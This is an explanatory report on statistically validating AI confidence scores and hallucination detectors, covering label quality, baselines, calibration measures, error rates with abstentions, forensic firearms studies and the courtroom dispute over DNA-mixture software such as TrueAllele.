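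*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) describes hallucination detection as a statistical test of this kind. The test assumes that a new answer is sound, and rejects that assumption if the model's uncertainty from word to word differs too much from the pattern in answers already known to be sound. The definition of "hallucination" depends on whoever labels those known answers, which can be a human expert or another AI model. A hospital that bought such a detector would still need to know the labeller's definition.

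A plan made in advance also makes it harder to try many versions and report only the best. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) disclose that they scored about 944 configurations on the same test answers, and they estimate that choosing the best of 84 combinations of settings raised the AUROC by only 0.002. A vendor that has not counted its attempts cannot give a similar estimate.

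A confidence score should be tested on answers the system produces in ordinary use. Many researchers have instead used manufactured mistakes, which are cheaper. For *HaluEval* (2023), a collection of 35,000 examples, researchers had ChatGPT write false answers and then select the most plausible ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector trained on such material reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval but only 66–69% on two sets of mistakes that models had made without being told to. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are correct. Manufactured examples can also be mislabeled, because a model may fail to follow the instruction to hallucinate, or may make a real mistake in an answer meant to be correct.

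The benefits office also needs a random sample of its letters if it wants to say how often they are wrong. Chen and colleagues instead built their test set from questions on which one model's answer shared little wording with the reference answer, so that their annotators would find more errors for the same effort. This is sensible for comparing detectors, but the 35% hallucination rate in their set is not the rate an ordinary user would encounter.

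**Labels.** Somebody qualified has to decide which outputs are right, and poor labels can make a weak detector look good. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined the common shortcut of marking an answer wrong if it shares too few words with the reference answer. With those labels, a detector based on word probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.852 on one set of questions, but it scored 0.584 when GPT-4o-mini labeled the answers by meaning instead. In a check of 200 answers, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched those of human annotators much more closely than the word-count labels did, though some were still wrong.

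For housing letters, the natural labellers are officers who handle such claims. At least two should label each sentence so that the office can report how often they disagree. They should not see the score, because an officer who sees 0.95 beside a sentence may check it less carefully, which would inflate the agreement between labels and scores.

Before crediting a detector with finding errors, the office should compare it with a very simple baseline on the same outputs, such as answer length, since wrong answers tend to be longer. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the length of a single answer reached an AUROC of 0.671 for one Llama model and 0.693 for one Mistral model, compared with 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy requires ten extra answers per question, which may not be worth the improvement.

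Answer length does not explain every good result. Rathmayr and colleagues found that length alone reached an AUROC of 0.664 on their test answers. When they compared only answers of similar length, their detector's AUROC fell slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881, so it was clearly using information other than length.

**Shuffled labels.** The last control is to assign the labels "right" and "wrong" at random and rerun the whole procedure. The AUROC should drop to about 0.5, since there is nothing left to learn. If it stays high, information about the test answers has leaked into the detector. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports this check. It also reports replacing the detector's inputs with random numbers, looking for duplicate questions, and making sure that no detector scored a question it had trained on.

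### PARALLAX as a case for these controls

Shuffling the labels does not catch every problem. In the study by Hussain and Kantarcioglu, one method scored a perfect 1.00 on MedHallu, a set of medical questions, and fell to 0.497 when the labels were shuffled, as it should. But the simple comparison of wording showed that the prompt contained the answer, so the perfect score was meaningless.

Four of the study's six datasets, including MedHallu, had that flaw. The wording baseline, which compared each false answer with the reference answer, scored 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Any detector that scored within 0.05 of the baseline got a warning mark in the results.

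The researchers also reran their own detector, DRIFT, on HaluEval questions with the model answering freely, and its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. This is probably the study's most useful result, because the detector stayed the same and only the source of the answers changed. On the legal questions, DRIFT scored 0.53 and SAPLMA 0.48, even though the wording alone would have given 0.89. A law firm would therefore learn very little from a vendor's average over all six datasets.

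Hussain and Kantarcioglu give more weight to the two datasets whose prompts don't include answers. DRIFT and SAPLMA reached about 0.91 on HaluBench with the main model and averaged about 0.88 across all twelve open models. According to the study's text, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth.

Both results are open to doubt because the study's figures are inconsistent. On RAGTruth, its tables list 0.78 for a method that measures how internal activity varies between repeated answers and 0.39 for another, both outside the stated range. On HaluBench, a diagram shows the wording baseline at about 0.50, but the tables list it as 0.77. If 0.77 is right, the best detectors' 0.91 is still an improvement, but a much smaller one than the diagram suggests.

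The RAGTruth test was also small. The researchers used 500 answers and kept a fifth for testing, which leaves about 100, roughly 31 of one kind and 69 of the other. With so few answers, a detector that only guessed would usually score between 0.38 and 0.62, so the test could easily miss a weak ability to find errors.

### Other results on RAGTruth

Three other studies contradict the finding that detectors do no better than chance on RAGTruth. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on answers that the tested models wrote themselves. *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) tested trained detectors and AI judges, which check whether an answer agrees with its source documents. Rathmayr and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of a separate "observer" model, which reads a finished answer and writes nothing.

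| Study | Who wrote the answers | Who labelled them | AUROC on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Probably six models from 2023 | People | 0.43–0.57, as stated in the text |
| Li and colleagues | The four models under test | GPT-4o-mini | 0.51–0.84; SAPLMA 0.70–0.78 |
| Parchiev and colleagues | Six models from 2023 | People | Best classifier 0.83–0.88; trained judge 0.92–0.94 |
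| Rathmayr and colleagues | Six models from 2023 | People | 0.88–0.89 |

The amount of training data may explain much of the difference. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on about 400 RAGTruth answers, and DRIFT turns each one into 49,164 numbers. Rathmayr and colleagues had 15,090 answers and reduced each to 512 numbers. When they skipped the reduction and kept the default settings, the classifier for their largest observer almost memorised its training answers. Its AUROC was 0.9995 on those answers but only 0.80 on new ones. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that 250 labelled examples were nearly enough, but they checked this on TruthfulQA, a different task.

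RAGTruth's human labels apply to answers written by older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, so Llama 3.3 70B was presumably reading other models' answers in the PARALLAX study. That alone cannot explain the low scores, because the observers in *Grounding Probes* also read other models' answers and succeeded. The range of 0.43 to 0.57 is best read as a result for those particular detectors with little training data. The claim that RAGTruth is unsolved for detectors of this type no longer holds, but the argument for the controls does, because it rests on the four flawed datasets.

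The higher figures also need some discounting. The six models in RAGTruth made unsupported statements at very different rates, from 9.3% of answers for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral 7B. A detector can therefore score higher by recognising a weak model's style, without finding any errors. Rathmayr and colleagues checked for this. Their best classifier scored 0.894 on all the answers together, but averaged 0.857 when they tested it on each model's answers separately. An office that uses only one model should ask for a per-model figure.

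Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested only open models, in English, and ran all 22 methods on only one of them. Other studies include some closed models. Villani and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and three smaller OpenAI models, using the word probabilities available through the company's interface. An observer can also read a closed model's answers, and the best observer reached 0.811 on answers from the 2023 version of GPT-4. Parchiev and colleagues used the closed model GPT-5.4-mini as a judge without special training, and it scored between 0.82 and 0.89 on RAGTruth, depending on the task.

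None of these studies tests how well a detector finds mistakes in answers from the strongest closed models now on sale. Those models probably make fewer mistakes, and the ones they do make may be harder to spot. A hospital whose product runs on such a model has no published figure to rely on, so it needs to test the detector on that product's outputs.

### Getting the same result again

A test result is of little use if the system has changed by the time a doctor reads the score. The judge in Weber showed how easily answers vary, but a score can also change when the prompt and the model's name stay the same. Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally trained their classifier with hidden states stored at one numerical precision and ran it at another, which lowered the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16. Companies often reduce precision to save memory, so a vendor could weaken a detector through a routine server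 change without noticing.

The log for each output should therefore record the numerical precision, the retrieved passages, the detector version, the threshold and the random seed (a number that fixes the model's random choices), as well as the prompt, documents and model version. Li and colleagues stored every generated answer and gave the same answers to all the detectors that could use them. An agency could likewise store the answers to its test cases, so that a later examiner can recompute the scores without querying the model again.

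Hussain and Kantarcioglu set the seed to 42 throughout and had the model choose its most probable word at each step. This helps others reproduce the study, but a single fixed run does not show how much a score would vary in daily use. The benefits office could run 100 files through the system five times each with different seeds. If 12 of the letters scored above 0.9 on some runs and below it on others, whether an officer reviewed those 12 would depend on chance.

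Repeated runs do not show which answer is right, since a model can make the same mistake every time. *The Detectability Gap* describes a model that gave the same wrong answer, *Bleak House*, to a question about Charles Dickens on all three runs. The office therefore still needs its officers' labels for the repeated runs.

Versions will change eventually, and the vendor may withdraw the old one. The office can keep a fixed set of labelled files and rerun the test on them after any change to the model, the prompt, the detector or the servers. The old labels still apply where the new letter makes the same statement, but officers have to label any new statements before the office can compare the two versions. The office also has to keep those files from the vendor, because a detector trained on them would do well on the next test without being better on new claims.

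## Measuring how often the score is wrong

After officers have labelled the test cases, the office must calculate an error rate from the labels. A confidence score has several error rates, although Daubert refers to the "known or potential rate of error" as if a method had only one. A vendor can therefore choose the most favourable rate without writing anything false.

### One test, several error rates

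Suppose a benefits office tests a tool on 1,000 closed housing claims, for which officers have already established whether the claimant qualifies. For each claim, the tool gives a yes-or-no answer and a confidence score.

| Score | Answers | Mean score | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or above | 600 | 0.96 | 540 | 60 | 90% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 250 | 0.80 | 175 | 75 | 70% |
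| Below 0.7 | 150 | 0.50 | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 0.851 | 775 | 225 | 77.5% |

The tool's overall error rate is 22.5%. If the office accepts answers without review only when they score at least 0.9, 60 of the 600 accepted answers are wrong, an error rate of 10%. Those 60 unreviewed errors are 27% of the tool's 225 wrong answers.

The vendor will probably advertise the 10% figure. The office needs it too, because it is the share of accepted answers that will be wrong, though it would change if harder claims began to arrive. The threshold catches 73% of the mistakes, but a buyer who hears "10% error rate" may assume that it catches 90%.

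None of these rates shows how far the displayed scores are from the truth. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). For each band, take the gap between the mean score and the share of right answers, multiply it by the band's share of all answers, and add up the results:

(0.6 × 0.06) + (0.25 × 0.10) + (0.15 × 0.10) = 0.076

On average, the scores are off by 7.6 percentage points, but ECE does not show in which direction. Here every band is overconfident, so subtracting the accuracy from the mean score (0.851 − 0.775) gives the same figure. If some bands were overconfident and others underconfident, the mean score could match the accuracy even when the ECE was large.

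The ECE also depends on the band boundaries. Suppose the top band consists of 300 answers scored 0.92, of which 288 are right, and 300 scored 1.00, of which 252 are right. The totals are the same as before. Splitting this band in two by score gives gaps of 4 and 16 points and raises the ECE from 0.076 to 0.100, though the answers are the same. Michael and colleagues gave scores of exactly 1.0 their own band, which would expose the 16-point gap in this example.

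A constant score can even have a perfect ECE, although it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. If the tool scores all 1,000 answers 0.775, they fall in one band, and the ECE is 0 because 77.5% of them are right. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a milder version of this. They trained a small open model with a reward for calibrated confidence, and its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve. The model had mostly moved its scores among a few high values. An extra training stage, with examples from the whole range of confidence, improved both measures.

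It is harder to get a good Brier score by giving every answer the same confidence score. The Brier score is the average, over all answers, of the squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. A right answer scored at 0.96 adds 0.0016 to the total before averaging, while a wrong one adds 0.9216. Assuming each answer's confidence score equals the mean for its band, the tool's Brier score is 0.149.

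| | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool as tested | 0.076 | 0.75 | 0.149 |
| A tool that always gives 0.775 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.174 |
| The tested tool, with its scores changed to 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.143 |

Poor calibration is sometimes easy to repair. The last row replaces each band's score with the share of its answers that were right, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The new scores necessarily fit these 1,000 claims because they were calculated from them, so the office would need fresh claims to test the repair. Poor discrimination is much harder to fix, because relabelling the constant score cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

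The Brier score reflects accuracy, calibration and discrimination together, so a poor Brier score does not show which of them is weak. However, a calibrated confidence score of *p* has an average squared error of *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 0.25. A Brier score clearly above 0.25 therefore means that the confidence scores are miscalibrated.

### How many cases are enough

The 10% error rate comes from 600 answers, and another 600 would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval, calculated by Wilson's method, runs from about 7.8% to 12.7%. Intervals calculated this way include the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. An office that had promised to keep errors below 12% could not yet be confident of doing so.

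A test with no errors also leaves the true error rate uncertain. Suppose a vendor reports 300 cases without a mistake. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test therefore supports only the claim that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives this upper limit approximately, so a claim of "under 0.1%" needs about 3,000 cases without an error. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, reviewed 25 answers that an automatic grader had marked correct and agreed with all of them, but noted that the grader could still be wrong on roughly 13% of such answers.

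Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, suggests that a company could address the Daubert factor on error rates with an upper bound of this kind instead of the rate it observed. That seems sensible, because it gives the company a reason to run a larger test. The company should also name its formula. Hoeffding's inequality, which Perrier lists, would put the upper bound for the 300 error-free cases at about 7%, because its margin doesn't narrow when there are no errors.

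All these calculations assume independence, but cases are often not independent. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports an FBI study in which 173 examiners compared fired bullets and cartridge cases. Examiners wrongly matched 20 of 2,842 pairs of bullets from different guns, or 0.7%. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.5% to 1.1%. But 80% of the examiners made no mistakes with bullets, and a few made several. A model that allowed for these differences gave an interval of 0.31% to 1.42%, nearly twice as wide.

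In a benefits office, the same thing could happen if 200 of the test claims depended on one rule that the tool misreads. The test would then contain much less information than 1,000 unrelated claims would. The office can account for this by resampling whole groups of related claims when it calculates the interval.

### Error rates for different groups

Suppose 100 of the 600 answers in the top band concern claimants who submitted translated documents, and 25 of those answers are wrong. Of the other 500, 35 are wrong. The error rates are then 25% and 7%, with intervals of about 18% to 34% and 5% to 10%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Scores average 0.96 in both groups, but 0.75 would be more accurate for claimants with translated documents.

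If the test included only 20 claimants from a small group and found no errors, the group's true error rate could still be as high as 14%. An office that wants a reliable figure for a small group has to test extra claims from that group, then give that group's claims less weight when it calculates the overall rate. It should also choose the groups before it sees the results, because among 20 groups with identical error rates, one would be expected to look unusual at the 95% level by chance.

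Measuring calibration separately for each group can also reveal errors that cancel out when the groups are combined. If a tool were overconfident about one group and equally underconfident about another of the same size, its scores could look perfectly calibrated overall.

### When the labels are wrong

So far the officers' labels have been correct. Many tests instead use an AI judge, which can label thousands of answers cheaply, but its mistakes change the measured error rate. A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening can correct for this if the testers know how often the judge is wrong.

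Suppose an AI judge labelled the 600 answers in the top band and passed 540 of them, or 0.90. On a separate set that experienced officers had labelled, the judge passed 98% of the right answers (its sensitivity) and rejected 60% of the wrong ones (its specificity). The corrected accuracy is:

(0.90 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.58 ≈ 0.862

Of the 600 answers, about 517 were right and 83 were wrong, an error rate of about 14%. The judge passed 540 answers, about 507 of the right ones and 33 of the wrong ones, so its verdicts alone would put the error rate at 10%.

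The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the two rates it uses. If the officers' set included 50 wrong answers and the judge rejected 30, the true specificity could be anywhere from about 46% to 72%. That uncertainty alone would put the corrected error rate between about 11% and 18%. The office would also be assuming that the judge does as well on the top band as on the officers' set, which may be optimistic because wrong answers with high scores are probably more plausible than other wrong answers.

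A weak judge makes the result very unstable because the denominator in the formula gets close to zero. In one test in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), an AI judge assessed two models' answers to biology questions. The denominator was 0.38 for one model and only 0.09 for the other, and dividing by 0.09 makes any error in the numerator about eleven times larger. Using the same correction for both models produced a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. An office that changes its model should therefore measure the judge's error rates again before reusing the correction.

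Some mistakes come from the answer key. Sánchez reviewed a test of 41 questions and found two that were defective when checked against their source documents. The key for a third question required a detail that the question had not asked for. Models from three companies happened to include the detail at least some of the time and received all 12 passes on that question, while models from the other three companies never passed. A single correction formula for all the models would not have fixed this, because the faulty key affected them differently.

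### Abstention and the firearms dispute

Many systems can decline to answer. Suppose the benefits tool answers only when its score is at least 0.9 and passes the other 400 claims to officers. It answers 600 claims and gets 60 wrong. The error rate is 10% if the 400 are left out, 6% if they count as right and 46% if they count as wrong.

Forensic scientists have argued about this choice for years. A firearms examiner who compares two bullets may report an identification (same gun), an elimination (different guns) or an inconclusive result. For bullets from different guns, examiners in the FBI study gave 20 identifications, 961 eliminations and 1,861 inconclusive results. For bullets from the same gun, they gave 1,076 identifications, 41 eliminations and 288 inconclusive results. The table shows the error rates under four rules from *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic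 Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025).

| How abstentions or inconclusives count | Benefits tool | Bullets from different guns | Bullets from the same gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| As right | 6% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Not at all | 10% | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| As half an error | 26% | 33% | 13% |
| As wrong | 46% | 66% | 23% |

Monson and colleagues at the FBI Laboratory left inconclusive results out of the errors but kept them in the total, which gives the lowest error rates. They argue that an inconclusive result cannot be false because the examiner makes no claim about whether the bullets match. A bullet may be damaged or carry too few marks, and an examiner who says so avoids a guess that could send an innocent person to prison. They also say that adding inconclusives to false identifications would combine an important measure of error with results that do not incriminate anyone.

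Other forensic researchers take a similar view. In *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) defend a handwriting study in which inconclusives counted as neither errors nor correct answers, arguing that performance has several dimensions. *Blind testing in firearms*, a report on a laboratory's quality checks, compares an inconclusive result to the detection limit of a toxicology test, below which the instrument cannot give a reading. But it also says that an inconclusive result can indicate a form of error when the evidence should have allowed an answer.

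Critics object that examiners can choose which comparisons count. Albright and Scurich (2024), in *A call for open science in forensics*, call the low published rates circular, because examiners do well on the comparisons they find easy enough to judge. An examiner could in principle get a perfect record by reporting "inconclusive" whenever a comparison was at all difficult. They also say that many of the supposedly challenging comparisons in the FBI study were easy, because the guns left visibly different kinds of marks. If so, even the 2.0% could be too low for difficult cases.

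One proposed compromise is to ask a panel of experts whether each item contained enough information for an answer, and to count an inconclusive result as an error only if the panel thought it did. But the panel can be wrong too. Monson and colleagues cite a palm-print study with 45 cases in which one examiner reported a match but the consensus was that the prints came from different people. The consensus was wrong in 36 of them.

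Luby and Kadane instead look at the pattern of inconclusives. If two of eight examiners call everything inconclusive and the other six never do, the examiners are the likely cause, but if all eight call the same item inconclusive, the cause is probably the item. Their statistical model attributed 87% of the inconclusives on bullets from different guns to differences among examiners, compared with 20% for different-source prints in a well-known fingerprint study. When they counted that share as failures, the rate for the bullets rose from 0.8% to 50.7%. (These figures leave out examiners who never eliminated a gun on the basis of its fine marks; some laboratories forbid doing so.) They call the result a "failure rate" because it measures how often examiners failed to reach the right answer, which is different from how often they matched a bullet to the wrong gun.

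An office could apply this idea by running several tools on the same claims. If they all decline a file, the file is probably missing a document. If only one declines it, the office has reason to check that tool.

Abstentions can also carry information about the true answer. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023), 228 examiners made 1,811 comparisons. They reported 36% of pairs from different guns as inconclusive but only 6% of pairs from the same gun, so an inconclusive result was evidence in the suspect's favour. Guyll and colleagues conclude that prosecutors should disclose such results to the defence. *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, which reviews several firearms studies, finds the same imbalance in some regions but not in others. In the fingerprint study, by contrast, undecided results were more common for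 prints from the same finger.

In a benefits office, abstentions may affect valid and invalid claims differently. If the 400 claims that the tool abstains on are mostly valid, most of the people who wait longest will be entitled to help. The office should publish the tool's abstentions separately for claimants who qualified and those who did not.

The study by Guyll and colleagues also shows that error rates can miss large differences in how often examiners reach the correct answer. Examiners wrongly eliminated 1 of 454 same-gun pairs from a Beretta pistol and none of 457 from a HiPoint. Despite these almost identical error rates, they identified only 87% of the Beretta pairs, compared with 99% of the HiPoint pairs, because they called 56 Beretta pairs inconclusive and only 3 HiPoint pairs.

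Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive Decisions and Error Rates in Forensic Science*, ask how well a method distinguishes matching from non-matching pairs. That is a better question than how to count an inconclusive result, and an office can answer it by publishing the whole table. "540 right, 60 wrong, 400 passed to an officer" is hardly longer than a percentage, and a reader can calculate any rate from it. If a regulator insists on one percentage, the safest choice is the error rate among answered claims, reported with the share of claims the tool answered. The 6% figure makes the tool look more accurate by including the 400 claims that officers will have to decide.

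### What recent tests have found

Of the recent tests, Sánchez's is the closest to office work. Models from six companies answered 41 questions, three times each, about an invented collection of financial and insurance documents, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They received only the documents they needed in one condition and had to search the whole collection in the other.

When GPT-5.6-sol was given only the necessary documents, it stated a confidence of at least 90% for all 123 answers. Its average confidence was 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. When it had to search for the documents, it still gave almost all its answers a confidence of at least 90%, and 81.4% of those were right. The 123 answers came from three attempts at each of 41 questions, so they are not independent. Treating them as 41 answers gives an interval of about 69% to 91% for the 82.9% accuracy,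 which is still well below the average confidence. A score like this is of little use as a filter, because a threshold of 90% would have accepted every wrong answer among the 123.

Anthropic's Fable 5 did much better. With only the necessary documents, its answers in the top band had an average confidence of 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. With the whole collection, the figures were 93.5% and 88.9%. The model was less reliable just below that band, where its confidence averaged 86% and it was right 13 times out of 20.

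These gaps may be exaggerated, because the grader sometimes rejected correct answers in an unexpected format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". A provisional rescoring lowered the share of wrong answers with a stated confidence of at least 80 from 72% to about 50% across the six models in the search condition. Confident mistakes remained common, but the exact percentage is not reliable.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, with three runs each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. When a model refused to answer, the researchers gave it a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would have rewarded models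 that refused the hardest questions.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, though one person's score is weak evidence about people in general. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score from guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence.

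That comparison is harsher than it sounds. A model that was right 70% of the time and always stated 70% would be perfectly calibrated, yet its Brier score would be 0.21, worse than the guesser's. So a score worse than 0.1875 does not prove that a model is miscalibrated. The score of 0.367 does prove it, because it is far above 0.25. The two leading models were also fairly accurate, which partly explains their low Brier scores. On the unknowable questions the best models were slightly underconfident, which would usually lead an office to do some unnecessary checking.

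Some models were also well calibrated in the life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ECE of 0.025 and GPT-o3 had 0.029, while the older Claude Haiku 3 had 0.267. The researchers could calculate the true probability of each answer from official mortality tables, so label errors are not a concern. But the task is unusually favourable because the model receives the person's sex, their minimum age and the required precision, and no document is missing or misleading.

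| Model and task | Mean stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, life expectancy | 53.4% | 53.8% |
| Fable 5, financial questions with only the necessary documents | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, the same questions | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, unsolved conjectures | 61.7% | 10.3% |

The last row comes from a study by Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. It gave a probability for each and attempted them over about three weeks. The researchers removed 13 problems, mostly because somebody had already solved them or their statements were defective. The model solved 9 of the remaining 87, with proofs that a computer has checked.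 Solving 9 open problems is impressive, but the model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54.

The 95% interval for the success rate is 5.5% to 18.5%. The ECE was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that the model would have got by giving every problem a probability of 0.5. Its ranking was better, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 0.75 or higher, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would therefore do well to start with the highest-rated problems but ignore the percentages. However, the AUROC is uncertain because the model solved only nine problems, some of them closely related. A standard approximation based on the nine successes gives a range of about 0.5 to 0.9.

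The way the model chose the problems probably made the overconfidence look worse. Selecting the cases with the highest estimates tends to favor those where the estimate is too high. An office that accepts only answers above a threshold makes a similar selection, which is one reason to measure the error rate among accepted answers directly. The study also measured a forecast made before the work began, whereas a benefits officer sees a score for an answer that already exists. The 51-point gap is therefore a poor guide to how wrong the scores on finished benefit decisions will be.

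## Independent review and acceptance by experts

An office has good evidence about a confidence score if it has measured the score's error rates on its own labelled cases. Many buyers will instead rely on outside reviews, and peer review is one of the Daubert factors. But a vendor that advertises its score as "independently reviewed" could mean any of four things.

| Kind of review | What it can show | What it can miss |
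|---|---|---|
| Publication: experts read a description of the method and results | The method makes sense and the reported results support the conclusions | Whether the product uses the method as described |
| Replication: outsiders repeat the test with their own data | The results do not depend on the developer's choices | Whether the version on sale performs the same way |
| Product audit: outsiders run the version on sale on labelled cases | That version's error rates on those cases | Why it makes mistakes, and faults that only rare cases trigger |
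| Code inspection: outsiders read the program and, ideally, run it | Whether the program does what its makers describe | How often the scores are wrong in practice |

Suppose a vendor's version of semantic entropy discards any sampled answer it cannot place in a group. The remaining answers agree more often, so the confidence scores are too high. Journal reviewers would not see the problem, because the published method keeps every answer. An audit might find that the scores are too high without showing why. Someone reading the code could find the line responsible, but would not learn how many decisions it affects.

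American courts have debated all these kinds of review in cases involving DNA-mixture software, whose output, like a confidence score, is a number that few people in the courtroom can check.

### What a DNA likelihood ratio means

Several people may leave DNA on one gun. Everyone inherits two variants, called alleles, at each place in the genome that a laboratory tests, and a swab from the gun contains a mixture of alleles from everyone who touched it. If there is very little DNA, some alleles may not show up and stray ones may appear.

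Human analysts often disagree about such mixtures. A 2016 report on forensic science by PCAST, a council of scientists that advised the US President, describes an experiment with a mixture from a real rape case. The two original analysts, who knew the other evidence, had concluded that the suspect might be a contributor. Seventeen others examined the mixture without knowing that evidence, and only one of them agreed.

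TrueAllele, made by the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, and its competitor STRmix use statistical models to do much of this work. They report a likelihood ratio:

probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the same results if an unrelated person contributed instead

A ratio of 1,000 means that the results are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if the suspect did not. It does not mean that the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the suspect contributed, because those odds also depend on the other evidence. If that evidence leaves ten equally likely people, the odds start at 1 to 9. Multiplying by 1,000 makes them about 111 to 1, a probability of 99%. If all 10,000 people in a town are equally likely, the odds start at 1 to 9,999, and the same ratio raises the probability to about 9%.

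Judges can also misinterpret the likelihood ratio. The New Jersey Appellate Division's opinion in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) describes it as comparing the probability that a person contributed DNA with the probability that an unrelated person did. That comparison would require the other evidence in the case, which the program does not have.

The ratio alone does not establish guilt. *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a 2024 review by Butler, Iyer and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that the ratio gives no information about how or when the DNA arrived. For example, a person can pick up someone else's DNA in a handshake and leave it on an object.

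A likelihood ratio is also harder to mark right or wrong than a benefits decision. Butler and colleagues write that no sample has a single true ratio, because analysts and programs make different assumptions. But a laboratory can test many ratios together. If the ratios are sound, at most about 1 in 1,000 people who did not contribute to a sample should get a ratio of 1,000 or more. If a laboratory made 100,000 comparisons with known non-contributors and found 600 such ratios, instead of 100 or fewer, it would have good evidence that the program's ratios are too high.

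### Who ran the tests, and on which mixtures

PCAST considered these programs a major improvement on human judgement alone. But it wanted several groups independent of the developers to test them on DNA mixtures that varied in the number of contributors, the alleles they shared and the amount of DNA from each. It said that peer-reviewed articles, accreditation and codes of ethics could not replace measurements of accuracy.

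It also found that the published evidence for some programs was good enough for mixtures of three people, but only if the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA and there was enough DNA overall. The DC Department of Forensic Sciences' *SAB Statement in Response to PCAST Report* mentions critics who considered the report scientifically unsound. STRmix's developers questioned the basis for the 20% limit, given the studies already in print, and Cybergenetics, another developer, called the council's limits arbitrary. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele solves 1963 Winnebago cold case using “inconclusive” DNA* cites a 2015 study in support of a much wider range of up to five unknown contributors, with shares as small as 1%.

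Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, appears to have led that study. By the time of Pickett's appeal, the company, crime laboratories or both had carried out 36 validation studies of TrueAllele, seven of which had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. According to the Appellate Division, Perlin was an author of six of those seven and gave professional guidance on the other.

A developer's own studies are useful because the developer knows how to run the program properly, and a new tool could hardly get started without them. But the developer chooses the samples and settings, and has little reason to publish a failure. Peer reviewers can do little about either problem because they see only what the developer submits. The dispute over the range was therefore partly about how much weight a developer's own results deserve.

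Butler and colleagues tried to judge the software's reliability from public data. After comments on their 2021 draft, they decided they could not give a general verdict on the ratios, largely because there is no true ratio to compare them with. They call this kind of software the best available tool, but only where tests on known samples of similar complexity support its use. They leave reliability to be judged for each kind of mixture and do not propose another general limit. They also found that the public validation data lacked the detail an outsider would need to make that judgment.

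Several laboratories offered to show the NIST review team their unpublished validation studies in private. The team declined because the public would then have to trust NIST instead of the laboratories. That is reasonable for a review meant to encourage open data. A hospital choosing an AI system might still accept a confidential audit, since a competent outsider's review is better than the vendor's word.

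### A defendant's request for source code

Courts began admitting TrueAllele before much independent evidence existed. In *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012), a Pennsylvania court accepted Perlin's argument that validation studies are the best test of source code. It cited two peer-reviewed studies but did not mention that Perlin had worked on both. Later courts relied on *Foley*, creating what the Appellate Division called a "house of cards" of authority. By 2021, eighteen courts had refused to allow an independent evaluation of the code.

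Corey Pickett was accused of taking part in a 2017 shooting in Jersey City that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. TrueAllele linked Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask. Perlin testified for the prosecution over two days at a hearing on whether the software was reliable enough to use. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code.

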